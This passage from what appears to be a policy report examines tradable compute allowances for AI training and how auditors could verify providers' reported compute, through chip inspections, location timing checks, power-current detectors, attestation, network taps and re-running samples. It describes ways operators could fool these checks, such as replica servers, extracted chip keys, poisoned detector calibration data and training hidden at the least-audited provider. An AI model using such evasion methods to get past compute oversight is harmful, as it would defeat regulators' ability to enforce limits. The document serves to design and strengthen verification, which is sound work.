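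Under buyer liability, the registry cancels the false allowances in the buyer's account, and the buyer has to find 0.09 × 10²⁶ FLOP elsewhere even though its own reports were accurate. Buyers would be careful about whom they bought from and might insist on insurance. This helps when the seller is abroad or no longer exists. However, a developer is unlikely to show its cloud records to a competitor, so buyers would mostly have to rely on reputation. That would hurt the small companies that Bornstein and Bedi hope will earn money from selling allowances.

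Buyer liability also requires a rule for deciding which allowances are false. If the seller had sold 0.10 to one firm and later 0.09 to another, the registry could cancel the second sale or reduce both in proportion. Cancelling the second sale is simpler, and buyers could tell from the order of the transfers whose allowances would be cancelled first.

For compute, I think—

though the choice is close—that seller liability is the better default inside one country, because the regulator can inspect the seller's records and the buyer can't.

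#### Keeping some allowances back

The regulator could also require sellers to keep a reserve. Withholding a tenth of every sale seems a natural match for a 10% error, but it would be far too little. The seller in the example understated its use by 10%, yet 47% of the allowances it sold were false. The reserve should depend on the seller's reported use instead:

safe sale = allowance − reported use × (1 + possible error)

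| Possible error | Highest true use (× 10²⁶ FLOP) | Safe sale (× 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 11% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 1.05 | None |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that robust auditing could achieve the 6% figure even if companies try to cheat. At the Commission's 30%, a firm that reports 0.81 can't safely sell anything. How much trade a scheme can allow therefore depends on how accurately compute is measured.

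### Monitors and penalties at American power stations

The Acid Rain Program combines seller liability with unusually good measurement. Most fossil-fuel power stations must monitor their emissions continuously and send hourly data every quarter to EPA, which publishes it. When a monitor fails, the station must fill the gap with an estimate. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets the rules for these estimates, which become harsher as the monitor becomes less reliable.

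| Share of hours with valid data | Length of gap | Sulphur dioxide level to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours before and after |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
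| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest level in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest level possible |

A power station with a broken monitor therefore risks having to surrender allowances for pollution it never emitted. EPA (2021) explains that this gives companies a reason to keep their monitors working. Between 2015 and 2019, 99.4% of the data from 3,963 generating units came from measurement, and only about 0.3% was of the kind most likely to overstate emissions. These figures don't separate the effect of the incentive from that of good equipment, but they do show that such a rule can operate while nearly all the data is still measured.

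The same approach would work for gaps in compute logs. Suppose the seller in the earlier example reported 0.81 because its logs for nine of the 90 days were missing. If the regulator assumes average use (40% utilisation) on those days, the total is 0.90. If it assumes full utilisation, the nine days count as 0.225 and the total is 1.035, so the seller has nothing to sell and must buy allowances. This would probably lead the seller to keep better logs in future.

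But default values can only fill gaps that the regulator knows about. EPA knows where the smokestacks are, but a developer that conceals a cloud contract leaves no visible gap in its records. Christoph compares metering compute to measuring carbon at the smokestack. The comparison is fair for chip-hours at one provider, but there is no single place to measure a developer's total across providers, and a meter doesn't show whose work the chips did.

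A power station that emits more than its allowances cover must pay a penalty for each excess ton, without waiting for EPA to demand it. According to EPA (2025), the penalty is $2,000 per ton adjusted for inflation, which comes to $5,053 for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. The station must also give up allowances to make up for the excess.

EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024) reports that every power station in the programme complied in 2022, when annual sulphur dioxide emissions were 93% below their 1995 level. Other changes in the power industry contributed to the fall. The compliance record is still stronger evidence than a similar record for leaded petrol would have been, because the petrol record would have depended on refiners' unverified production figures.

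### Europe's carbon market

The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, relies more on professional verifiers. Many factories calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn, much as a provider calculates compute from its chips and the hours they run. An accredited verifier then checks the annual report, and the company surrenders enough allowances to cover its emissions. Companies responsible for more than 99% of emissions have typically complied. But each company chooses and pays its own verifier, so the system depends on national accreditation bodies to supervise the verifiers.

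In the EU carbon market, a company that surrenders too few allowances pays €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the missing allowances. Mondaq's *Carbon Arbitrage In AI Data Center Siting* puts the recent price of an allowance at $78–79 a ton. By the formula for seller liability, a fine of this size alone deters under-reporting only if the chance of detection is at least a third to a half. This fine is enough in the EU because verifiers check every company every year. A scheme with occasional random audits would need much larger fines.

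#### Too many allowances

European governments issued the first carbon allowances before they had any verified data on emissions. When the first verified figures came out in spring 2006, emissions for 2005 turned out to be about 4% lower than the allowances for that year. The price of an allowance fell from around €30 to about half that within days. It was close to zero by 2007, partly because companies couldn't carry allowances over into the scheme's next phase.

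As Christoph notes, regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the system have fallen by about 47%. A compute regulator could avoid the early mistake by collecting verified figures on compute use for at least a year before it issues any allowances. If those figures determined how many free allowances developers received, developers would have reason to exaggerate their use, so the regulator would also have to check for overstatement.

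#### Stolen allowances and stolen tax

In January 2011 the European Commission suspended most transfers of carbon allowances after thieves broke into accounts in several national registries and took about 2 million allowances, worth around €30 million. That was a tiny part of the market, but buyers couldn't be sure whether the allowances on offer were stolen, and trading for immediate delivery nearly stopped for weeks. The EU has since moved to a single registry, where a second person must approve transfers and most take effect only after a delay. If buyers were liable for false compute allowances, any audit that found a large error could cause a similar panic.

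Tax fraud cost far more. Criminals bought allowances from another EU country without paying value-added tax, sold them at home with the tax added, and disappeared without paying that tax to the government. In December 2009 Europol estimated the loss at about €5 billion over 18 months, and said that fraud accounted for up to 90% of trading in some countries. The allowances were genuine, so checking serial numbers would not have helped. Governments stopped most of the fraud by changing how they collected the tax.

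Both crimes were easier because people with no factories could open accounts and move valuable allowances in minutes. A compute registry could admit only firms whose own compute use it verifies. This would exclude most fraudsters, but also brokers and traders who make it easier to find a fair price.

### A FLOP is not a tonne

Trading compute allowances can concentrate compute in one model, just as pooling can. Carbon trading doesn't have this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate whoever emits it. Without a ceiling on each training run, the highest bidder could use the compute market to train the largest model.

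A trading ratio would make such concentration more expensive. Suppose a developer must surrender two allowances for every unit of compute above 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. The three-provider developer would then need allowances for 1.48 × 10²⁶ FLOP to carry out its run of 1.24 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it bought the allowances of nine other firms, and all ten firms had started with 10²⁶ FLOP each, its largest possible run would be 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 10²⁷ FLOP without the ratio. That is still more than five times what any of the firms could do alone. To apply the ratio, the regulator would also have to recognise which jobs belong to the same run.

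American air-pollution rules do something similar where the location of emissions matters. Under the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, a power station can buy allowances from another state, but if a state's total emissions exceed a set level, those responsible have to surrender extra allowances. EPA calculates how many they owe after the year ends. For compute, a penalty imposed that late might not stop a developer that badly wants the model.

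#### Who sets the risk weights?

Two runs of the same size may not be equally dangerous. Christoph's multipliers adjust for this, but they make the permits depend on judgement. In the earlier example, changing the multiplier from 0.8 to 1.2 raised the developer's requirement by half, which is more than most measurement errors would. Evaluators would also have to choose the multiplier before training, when they can examine the developer's safeguards and older models but not the new model.

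Multipliers also loosen the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, permits for 10²⁷ FLOP would allow 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The regulator could issue fewer permits to compensate, but developers would then gain less from improving their safeguards.

Christoph points out that banks already face risk-weighted rules, under which riskier loans require more capital. Bank regulators found that large banks' own models could produce very low weights, so the latest international standards prevent banks from using those models to reduce the requirement below 72.5% of the standard calculation. A minimum multiplier would limit the damage from a lenient evaluator in the same way.

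### A market with few traders

The Acid Rain Program covered 3,236 generating units at 1,135 power stations in 2023, according to EPA's *Progress Report*. A market in compute allowances might have only a dozen serious participants. If the five large American developers received allowances in proportion to the capacity they used at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would hold 54% between them. Either could keep allowances from a smaller rival by refusing to sell or by buying more than it needed.

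The regulator could limit how many allowances a firm may hold and make unused ones expire. It could also auction them regularly, so that a newcomer doesn't have to buy from a competitor. Auctions would raise public money, whereas free allocation gives the value of the allowances to existing firms. Growiec and colleagues include state-issued compute permits in their survey of policies for spreading the gains from AI more widely. Bornstein and Bedi prefer free allocation because they fear companies would otherwise move abroad.

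Financial bets on the price of compute could create another reason to manipulate the market. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, asked for comments on contracts tied to computing power and on the risk of manipulation, according to Reuters' *US CFTC seeks comments on compute derivatives amid growing AI demand*. A developer with many allowances could withhold them to raise the price of usable compute and profit from such a contract.

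### Transfers across borders

When a firm sells allowances to a firm in another country, the buyer's government has to rely on measurements made by the seller's government. Firms in a country with lax auditors could make money by selling false surpluses abroad. Christoph suggests that groups of countries recognise one another's audits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that an international agency certify national rules, and that only countries with certified rules be allowed to import advanced chips. The same certificate could determine whose allowances other countries accept. For sales from uncertified countries, buyer liability makes more sense, because the buyer's regulator has no power over the seller.

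Compute can also move to countries without a cap. Carbon prices already influence where companies build data centres, according to Mondaq, which compares the European price with about $29 a ton in California and nothing in Texas. Free allowances may make this worse unless the regulator withdraws them when a firm leaves. For example, if providers B and C are in countries outside the scheme and the regulator counts only provider A, the developer can report 0.62 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sell the remaining 0.38 × 10²⁶. If the buyer then uses its full 1.38 × 10²⁶, the two firms perform 2.62 × 10²⁶ FLOP under a cap of 2.00 × 10²⁶, including the developer's work at B and C. Counting a developer's use wherever it happens would prevent this, but the regulator would need records from foreign providers.

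Countries would also have to agree on how to divide a common cap. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts a serious dispute between the United States and China over the scenario's limit on robots. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. For compute, the positions would probably be reversed, since the United States has most of the world's AI supercomputer performance but only about a quarter of China's population.

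## How can auditors check what a provider reports?

When provider B reports that the developer used 12,000 of its chips for 90 days, an auditor has to establish that the chips exist at the stated site, that B's records account for all the chips' hours, and that the chips did the work the records describe. B has an incentive to underreport, because it could lose a large customer if the developer reaches its limit.

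In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of evidence for checking large-scale AI work. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on network cables, and external sensors that measure things such as power draw. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer could verify compliance if it were fully developed, so a cheating state would have to get past all six. They expect that cheats could circumvent the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

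### Are the chips where the provider says they are?

The best-established check is a visit to the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald set out the steps for chips exported from the United States:

1. The company sends the auditor its list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, its delivery records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors.
2. At the site, inspectors compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the list, and check that the equipment works.
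3. They take photographs stamped with the time and place, and copy the matching inventory records.
4. They report any discrepancies, which can lead to another visit or an investigation.

Inspectors need a reliable list to compare with what they see. BIS's records show how many chips a customer has received over the years, which may be very different from the number now at a site. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

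A 2026 criminal case shows how fake servers could deceive inspectors during a site visit. American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges a scheme to replace servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Checking the stickers alone would not have exposed the replicas. It would be much harder to pass off replicas if inspectors switched the servers on and verified the chips' identities using their built-in cryptographic keys.

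Video inspection is cheaper but easier to stage, especially now that AI can generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor direct the camera, for example by choosing which rack to open or giving staff a code to hold up.

An agency could also inspect a few chips through a random return request. It would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office, where staff would examine them and send them back. The short deadline would make it hard for an owner to fetch a chip from another country in time. No agency does this yet, and it may suit newer hardware less well than the H100, because the chips in a rack of 72 B200s sit four to a tray and removing one puts three others out of service.

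A location check leaves the chip in place. A server at a known site sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 km

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 km away. It can't be in Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. But if someone extracts the key that identifies the chip, a different device near the server can answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider key extraction the main security problem. The timing check also can't find a chip that is switched off or still in a warehouse.

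Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A rough prototype works on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

Missing chips matter for a compute limit because the developer may be using them at a site that nobody audits. If B lists 2,000 chips as spares in storage but the developer is actually training a model on them elsewhere, they add 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Auditors can use these checks to discover that the spares are gone, but not to find chips that were never on a list.

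### Are all their hours accounted for?

Once the auditor knows how many chips a site has, it also knows how many chip-hours the site's records must explain. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what each chip did, the auditor verifies as many entries as it can, and the remainder shows how much hidden work was possible:

unexplained hours = chips × hours in the period − verified working hours − verified idle hours

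Provider C's 8,000 chips provide 17.28 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the auditor can verify 16.28 million of these, an undisclosed workload could have used the remaining million to perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is about 1.4% of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit, so the auditor could reasonably stop there. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, however, that much compute would be enough for a banned training run.

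Power meters work well for checking hours that the register lists as idle. An H100 draws up to 700 watts when busy and roughly a tenth of that when idle, so 1,000 supposedly idle chips that were training would add about 0.6 megawatts to the site's consumption. Network records also help, because idle chips should not be exchanging data. It is much harder to tell whether a busy chip was doing the work listed in the register, such as answering users' questions, or something else.

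*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to check a provider's reports from outside the machine. A sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small language model, ran it or sat idle. Kimpson then fitted a detector only to recordings of the permitted work, inference and idling. The detector flags whatever looks different, so it needs no examples of training or of ways an operator might disguise it.

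With a complete set of recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with inference, it caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, separate detectors on C's 8,000 chips would raise about 900 false alarms an hour, so an auditor would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on any of them.

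The operator could also tamper with the recordings, because the auditor makes them on the operator's own hardware. Some of the recordings are used to set the detector's alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings, detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero, and nothing in the detector's output showed a problem. A test with openly declared training didn't reveal it either, because the detector still flagged nearly all of that training. To prevent this, someone the auditor trusts would have to control the machine during recording.

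Leaving out a kind of permitted work is safer, because the detector then usually flags that work when it runs. But a cloud company whose customers bring new software every week would set off alarms constantly. The method is better suited to a cluster that does one thing, as provider C's would if it only answered users' questions. Kimpson's model had just 168 million parameters, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on a full cluster or against an operator who adapts to the detector.

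### Did the chips do the declared work?

#### Attestation

A chip that supports attestation contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the machine starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then computes a hash of its software and signs the hash with the secret key. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes but doesn't reveal the software. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program the developer declared.

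The H100 already has this feature, which Nvidia sells to customers who want to keep their data secret from the cloud company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds it better suited to jobs on a single chip than to training runs on thousands. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections in Intel's processors. A chip's owner has plenty of time to try to extract the key and could use it to sign false reports.

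The ideal chip for verifying a compute limit would count its own operations and sign the total. The H100 has operation counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding software faults, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centres.

#### Network taps

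A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that would use taps to collect evidence without showing the auditor anything confidential:

1. Every cable between the cluster and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway rewrites the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as its exact timing.
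3. It computes hashes of the contents and sends only those to the auditor.
4. A glass splitter gives the provider a copy of everything the auditor receives, so the provider can check that nothing else got out.
5. The provider stores the original data. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the provider must produce the matching data for a check in a secure facility.

The chips could still do secret work, but the developer would have trouble getting the results out. Keeping the results in requires guards and sensors at the site, because a single hidden cable or radio link would bypass the gateway. The design is only a specification so far. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

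The gateway is designed for clusters that answer users' questions, where the traffic is mostly text. Training is harder to check. If the developer trains one model across A, B and C, each site legitimately sends out huge parameter updates, and the auditor has to work out whether they contain anything else.

#### Re-running a sample

The most direct test is to repeat part of the work. During a training run, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and gives the auditor hashes of the saved versions. The auditor later picks two consecutive versions. A trusted cluster loads the first, repeats the training steps with the same data and settings, and compares the result with the second. The auditor only has to learn whether they match. Repeating the steps also shows how many operations they took, which would give the auditor a utilisation figure that doesn't come from the developer.

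*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that reduces how much computation must be repeated for a check. It divides a model's layers into blocks and records the values that pass between them, so the customer can have one block re-run inside a protected area of a processor. It is meant for customers checking whether a company did the fine-tuning they paid for, but an auditor could use the same approach.

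If a re-run matches the provider's reported result, it proves that the declared work is genuine. The chips may have done other work as well, so auditors also need compute accounting. A cheating provider might also declare fake work, designed to pass the test while the chips do something else. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved research problem.

| Method | What the auditor sees | What stays confidential | Readiness in 2026 |
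|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Machines, serial numbers, layout of the site | Models, data, code | In use |
| Random returns | The requested chips | Everything else at the site | Untried |
| Location check | A chip's greatest possible distance from a server | Its exact location and its work | Prototype |
| Register and power readings | Job times, numbers of chips, electricity use | Models, data, code | Meters are common, matching to declared work tested on one chip |
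| Attestation | Chip's identity, hash of its software | Software, models, data | On sale, but not secure against a determined owner |
| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic | The traffic itself | Pilot under way |
| Re-running | Whether the results match | Models and data, if the cluster is secure | Pilot under way |

### Where do the designs disagree?

#### On-chip security

Baker and colleagues think security features inside chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they warn that suppliers may be untrustworthy and that insecure chips might have to be replaced. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends that researchers give this idea very low priority. Someone at the factory can sabotage a chip in ways that are hard to detect even with an electron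 microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

Cankaya proposes instead that each side bring its own computers. Three small clusters, one trusted by the provider, one by the verifier and one by a third party, sit in a sealed room at the provider's site and re-run the same samples. No result leaves the room unless all three clusters agree. The only parts both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as glass splitters, which they can examine under a microscope.

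This argument is strongest between rival states. An American regulator checking an American cloud company has much less reason to fear that Nvidia has sabotaged the chips on the company's behalf.

#### Adding devices to existing data centres

Cankaya thinks engineers could add verification equipment to existing sites within weeks or months, using mostly parts already on sale, and hopes to keep its cost below 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more cautious in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Their plan needs purpose-built devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified. They judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart fall in between, estimating that one type of add-on processor could be ready for existing chips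 in less than two years.

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. Cankaya's working paper leaves secure installation for later and lists several unsolved problems, including whether splitters work at the speeds of the links used for training. A system that monitors only text going in and out could therefore be ready much earlier than one that covers training, which most compute limits target.

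#### Exact reproducibility

Even when a provider is honest, running the same program twice on AI chips can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. For example, a chip that rounds to three digits after each addition gets 100 for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first.

Cankaya wants re-runs to match exactly. Otherwise a cheat could hide information in the small differences that rounding causes, and the three clusters might produce conflicting results for honest work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding. For this to work, the operator has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model between chips and how many requests the chips processed together.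 The demonstration used a model with 4 billion parameters, and the software isn't yet built for speed.

Other researchers accept a close match. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* measures how well a permitted computation predicts each word that leaves the cluster. Better predictions leave less room for smuggled results. An auditor checking a compute limit can probably accept small mismatches, since they mainly need to know that a job of the declared size took place.

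Cryptography might one day remove the need for re-running. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data. Cankaya reports that one such system needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. At 40% utilisation, the processing takes less than half a second, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long.

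#### Pilots

Two companies are testing parts of these designs on real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's own pilot, which combines network taps and re-running on a rack of H200s, and a testbed of H100 servers at the start-up Lucid Computing. A government-funded team tries to defeat Lucid's methods and is allowed to publish its findings, including failures. Neither company has reported results from these trials, so Kimpson's measurements on a single chip are currently better evidence than anything from a complete system.

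### How much do the parties trust one another?

| Situation | What the auditor can rely on | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulator | Courts, access to staff, chip makers' attestation | Embedded auditors, whistleblowers, invoices, power meters |
| Accredited private auditors abroad | Chip makers' attestation, the threat of losing access to chips | Unannounced visits, location checks, copies of logs |
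| Rival states | Very little beyond equipment that each side can inspect | Guarded sites, network taps, sensors, re-running on both sides' computers, intelligence |

A domestic regulator could do a great deal simply by stationing auditors permanently at large developers and providers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at American nuclear power plants. An auditor inside the developer would be especially useful when the developer uses several providers, because its engineers need tools that show all the clusters they can use. If the list of jobs includes a provider that has filed no report, the auditor can ask about it the same day. The regulator should rotate these auditors, since people who share an office for years may become reluctant to accuse one another.

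Whistleblowers can reveal things that logs don't record, such as an instruction to label training as inference. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties if these exceed $1 million. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI developers, but mainly staff who work on safety risks, so a technician at provider B who noticed unrecorded chips would probably need protection under another law.

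An American regulator usually can't enter a building abroad without permission or compel staff there to talk. But it can make inspections a condition of receiving chips, so that a data centre that refuses one gets no more. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that companies' statements about their compliance need corroboration, because anyone planning to evade export controls won't admit it. The article also raises the question of who can safely do the checking. In 2021 the American government warned businesses not to rely on audits for forced labour in China's Xinjiang region, partly because the authorities there had reportedly detained and threatened auditors.

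Rival states must each assume that the other government is helping its companies cheat and that inspectors may be spies. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet, so states could begin by counting chips and installing cameras. They would also need a procedure for ambiguous findings, because a hash that fails to match may mean a secret training run or a memory fault. Cankaya argues that the agreement would soon collapse if every fault counted as a violation, but that cheats would blame faults if that were accepted as an excuse. Cankaya therefore proposes that both sides test the system together beforehand to learn which errors are normal, and agree on how much more the provider must disclose after each unexplained error.

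Cankaya also doubts that checking total training compute would be enough between rivals, because the total doesn't reveal what a model can do or how its owner uses it. The more a rule depends on such details, the more of a provider's secrets the auditor's equipment has to handle.

### Who would do the auditing?

BIS is the obvious candidate to check chips abroad, but it has few people for the job. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* reports that BIS does about 1,500 checks a year on exported goods of all kinds and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), drawing on reporting by The Atlantic, reports that BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, three or four of whom at a time had been guarding the Commerce Secretary. The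 department said this was temporary and a response to threats.

BIS's budget for 2026 was $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and the administration requested $450 million for 2027. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* explains that the request would pay for 290 more agents and increase the number of officers abroad from 25 to over 65. In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

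More staff won't be enough if nobody follows up on their findings. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024. BIS had selected 642 shipments to check out of more than 9.3 million exports. It never carried out 23 of these checks and left another 76 open past its deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases, it hadn't put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit, partly because their software couldn't alert them to overdue checks. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) had already called on the department to plan its workforce better.

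#### Private auditors

Grunewald proposes that importers of AI chips hire private auditors, which BIS would accredit and supervise. Accounting firms, industrial testing companies and new specialists could apply. About 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of discovering within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted. Grunewald estimates the cost at $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' price. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for sending people to data centres in other countries, but even ten times as much would be only 0.05% of the chips' price.

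No accreditation system exists yet. BIS would need an estimated six to 14 people to run a programme that checks where chips are and who has them. Auditing a register of workloads takes longer and requires people who understand AI training, whom developers also want to hire.

The larger concern is that the company being inspected hires and pays the auditor. An auditor that finds violations may not be hired again, and if auditors compete on price, the cheapest inspection may also be the least thorough. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms routinely reported illegal levels as legal. Researchers including the economist Esther Duflo randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about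 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

A compute regulator could copy all three changes. It should also bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they inspect, and make them wait before taking a job at one. An accounting firm that advises provider A on its taxes has a financial reason not to report missing chip-hours.

### What changes with several providers?

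If providers A, B and C each hire their own auditor, the regulator may receive three sound reports that can't be combined. Every provider should log its jobs in the same format so that an auditor can compare entries from different sites. If each provider also sends the auditors a hash of its log every hour, they can detect whether it has rewritten the log before an inspection. One lead auditor should be responsible for the developer's total and be allowed to question the other auditors' work. Financial audits of companies with many subsidiaries are organized in a similar way.

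The providers' clocks must also roughly agree. A one-minute error in A's clock affects at most 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP of its work, which is far too little to matter for the total. But to match a burst of data leaving A with one arriving at B, an auditor needs the clocks to agree to within about a second. Financial markets already do much better, since European rules require the fastest traders to keep their clocks accurate to 100 millionths of a second. Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic in Frankfurt.

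Inspections should cover the same moment at every provider. A developer can move a job between cloud companies much faster than an inspector can travel, so if auditors visit provider A in March and provider B in April, hidden work could be at B in March and at A in April. Auditors can instead choose a moment without warning, require every provider to preserve its records of what each chip was doing then, and visit the sites afterward to check samples.

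The least reliable provider limits what the auditors can conclude. The developer stays just under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP if provider C's chips are used only to answer users' questions. If those chips were secretly used for the training at A and B as well, the developer would reach the limit in less than two days. Even perfect audits of A and B can't rule this out, and a developer that wanted to hide training would run it at the provider with the weakest controls.

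If auditors can't check a provider properly, the regulator could assume that the provider's chips were training at full utilisation. For C, this would add 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and put the developer well over the limit. The developer would then have to persuade C to accept better audits or switch to another provider.

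## How much error and hidden compute can a shared limit bear?

Even if auditors find nothing wrong at providers A, B and C, the three figures are still estimates. A regulator comparing their total with a limit must know how far off the total might be. The usual measure is the standard error. If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the true value and about 95% within two.

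### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose each provider's figure has a standard error of 10%. In units of 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 6.22 at A, 3.73 at B and 2.49 at C. If the errors are unrelated, an overestimate at one provider will often offset an underestimate at another. The squares of the standard errors then add up:

√(6.22² + 3.73² + 2.49²) ≈ 7.7, or 6.2% of the total of 124

If all three providers assume the same wrong utilisation, their errors point in the same direction and nothing cancels:

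6.22 + 3.73 + 2.49 ≈ 12.4, or 10% of the total

Most real cases lie between the two. If r is the correlation between any two providers' errors, the standard error of the total is 10% × √(0.38 + 0.62r), where 0.38 is the sum of the squares of the providers' shares (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A correlation of 0.5 gives a standard error of 8.3%.

Adding providers only reduces the effect of unrelated errors. If ten providers of equal size each have a standard error of 10%, the standard error of their total falls to 3.2% when the errors are unrelated but stays at 10% when they all come from one shared assumption. A regulator should therefore focus first on shared assumptions, such as a default utilisation or a formula for converting power into FLOP.

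Correlated errors are easy to overlook when adding up estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips smugglers have moved to China, divides 2025 into three periods. Its model applies the same random adjustment to all three, because treating them as independent would have made the annual total look more certain than it was.

A standard error also describes only honest mistakes, and the error isn't random for a developer that knows its utilisation is higher than the regulator's default.

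### Where to draw the line

With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the regulator has to decide what measured total counts as a breach. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed breaches. Flagging a developer whose true total was 0.9 × 10²⁶ would be a false accusation, while clearing the developer in the example, which used 1.24 × 10²⁶, would miss a breach.

| Line (FLOP) | False accusation, 6.2% error | Missed breach, 6.2% error | False accusation, 10% error | Missed breach, 10% error |
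|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 × 10²⁶ | 50% | Under 0.1% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 1.00 × 10²⁶ | 4% | 0.1% | 13% | 2.5% |
| 1.10 × 10²⁶ | Under 0.1% | 3% | 1.3% | 12% |
| 1.16 × 10²⁶ | Under 0.1% | 14% | 0.2% | 25% |

Courts would probably want some protection for a developer that is exactly at the limit. To keep its chance of a false accusation at 5%, the regulator can use:

line = limit × (1 + 1.645 × standard error)

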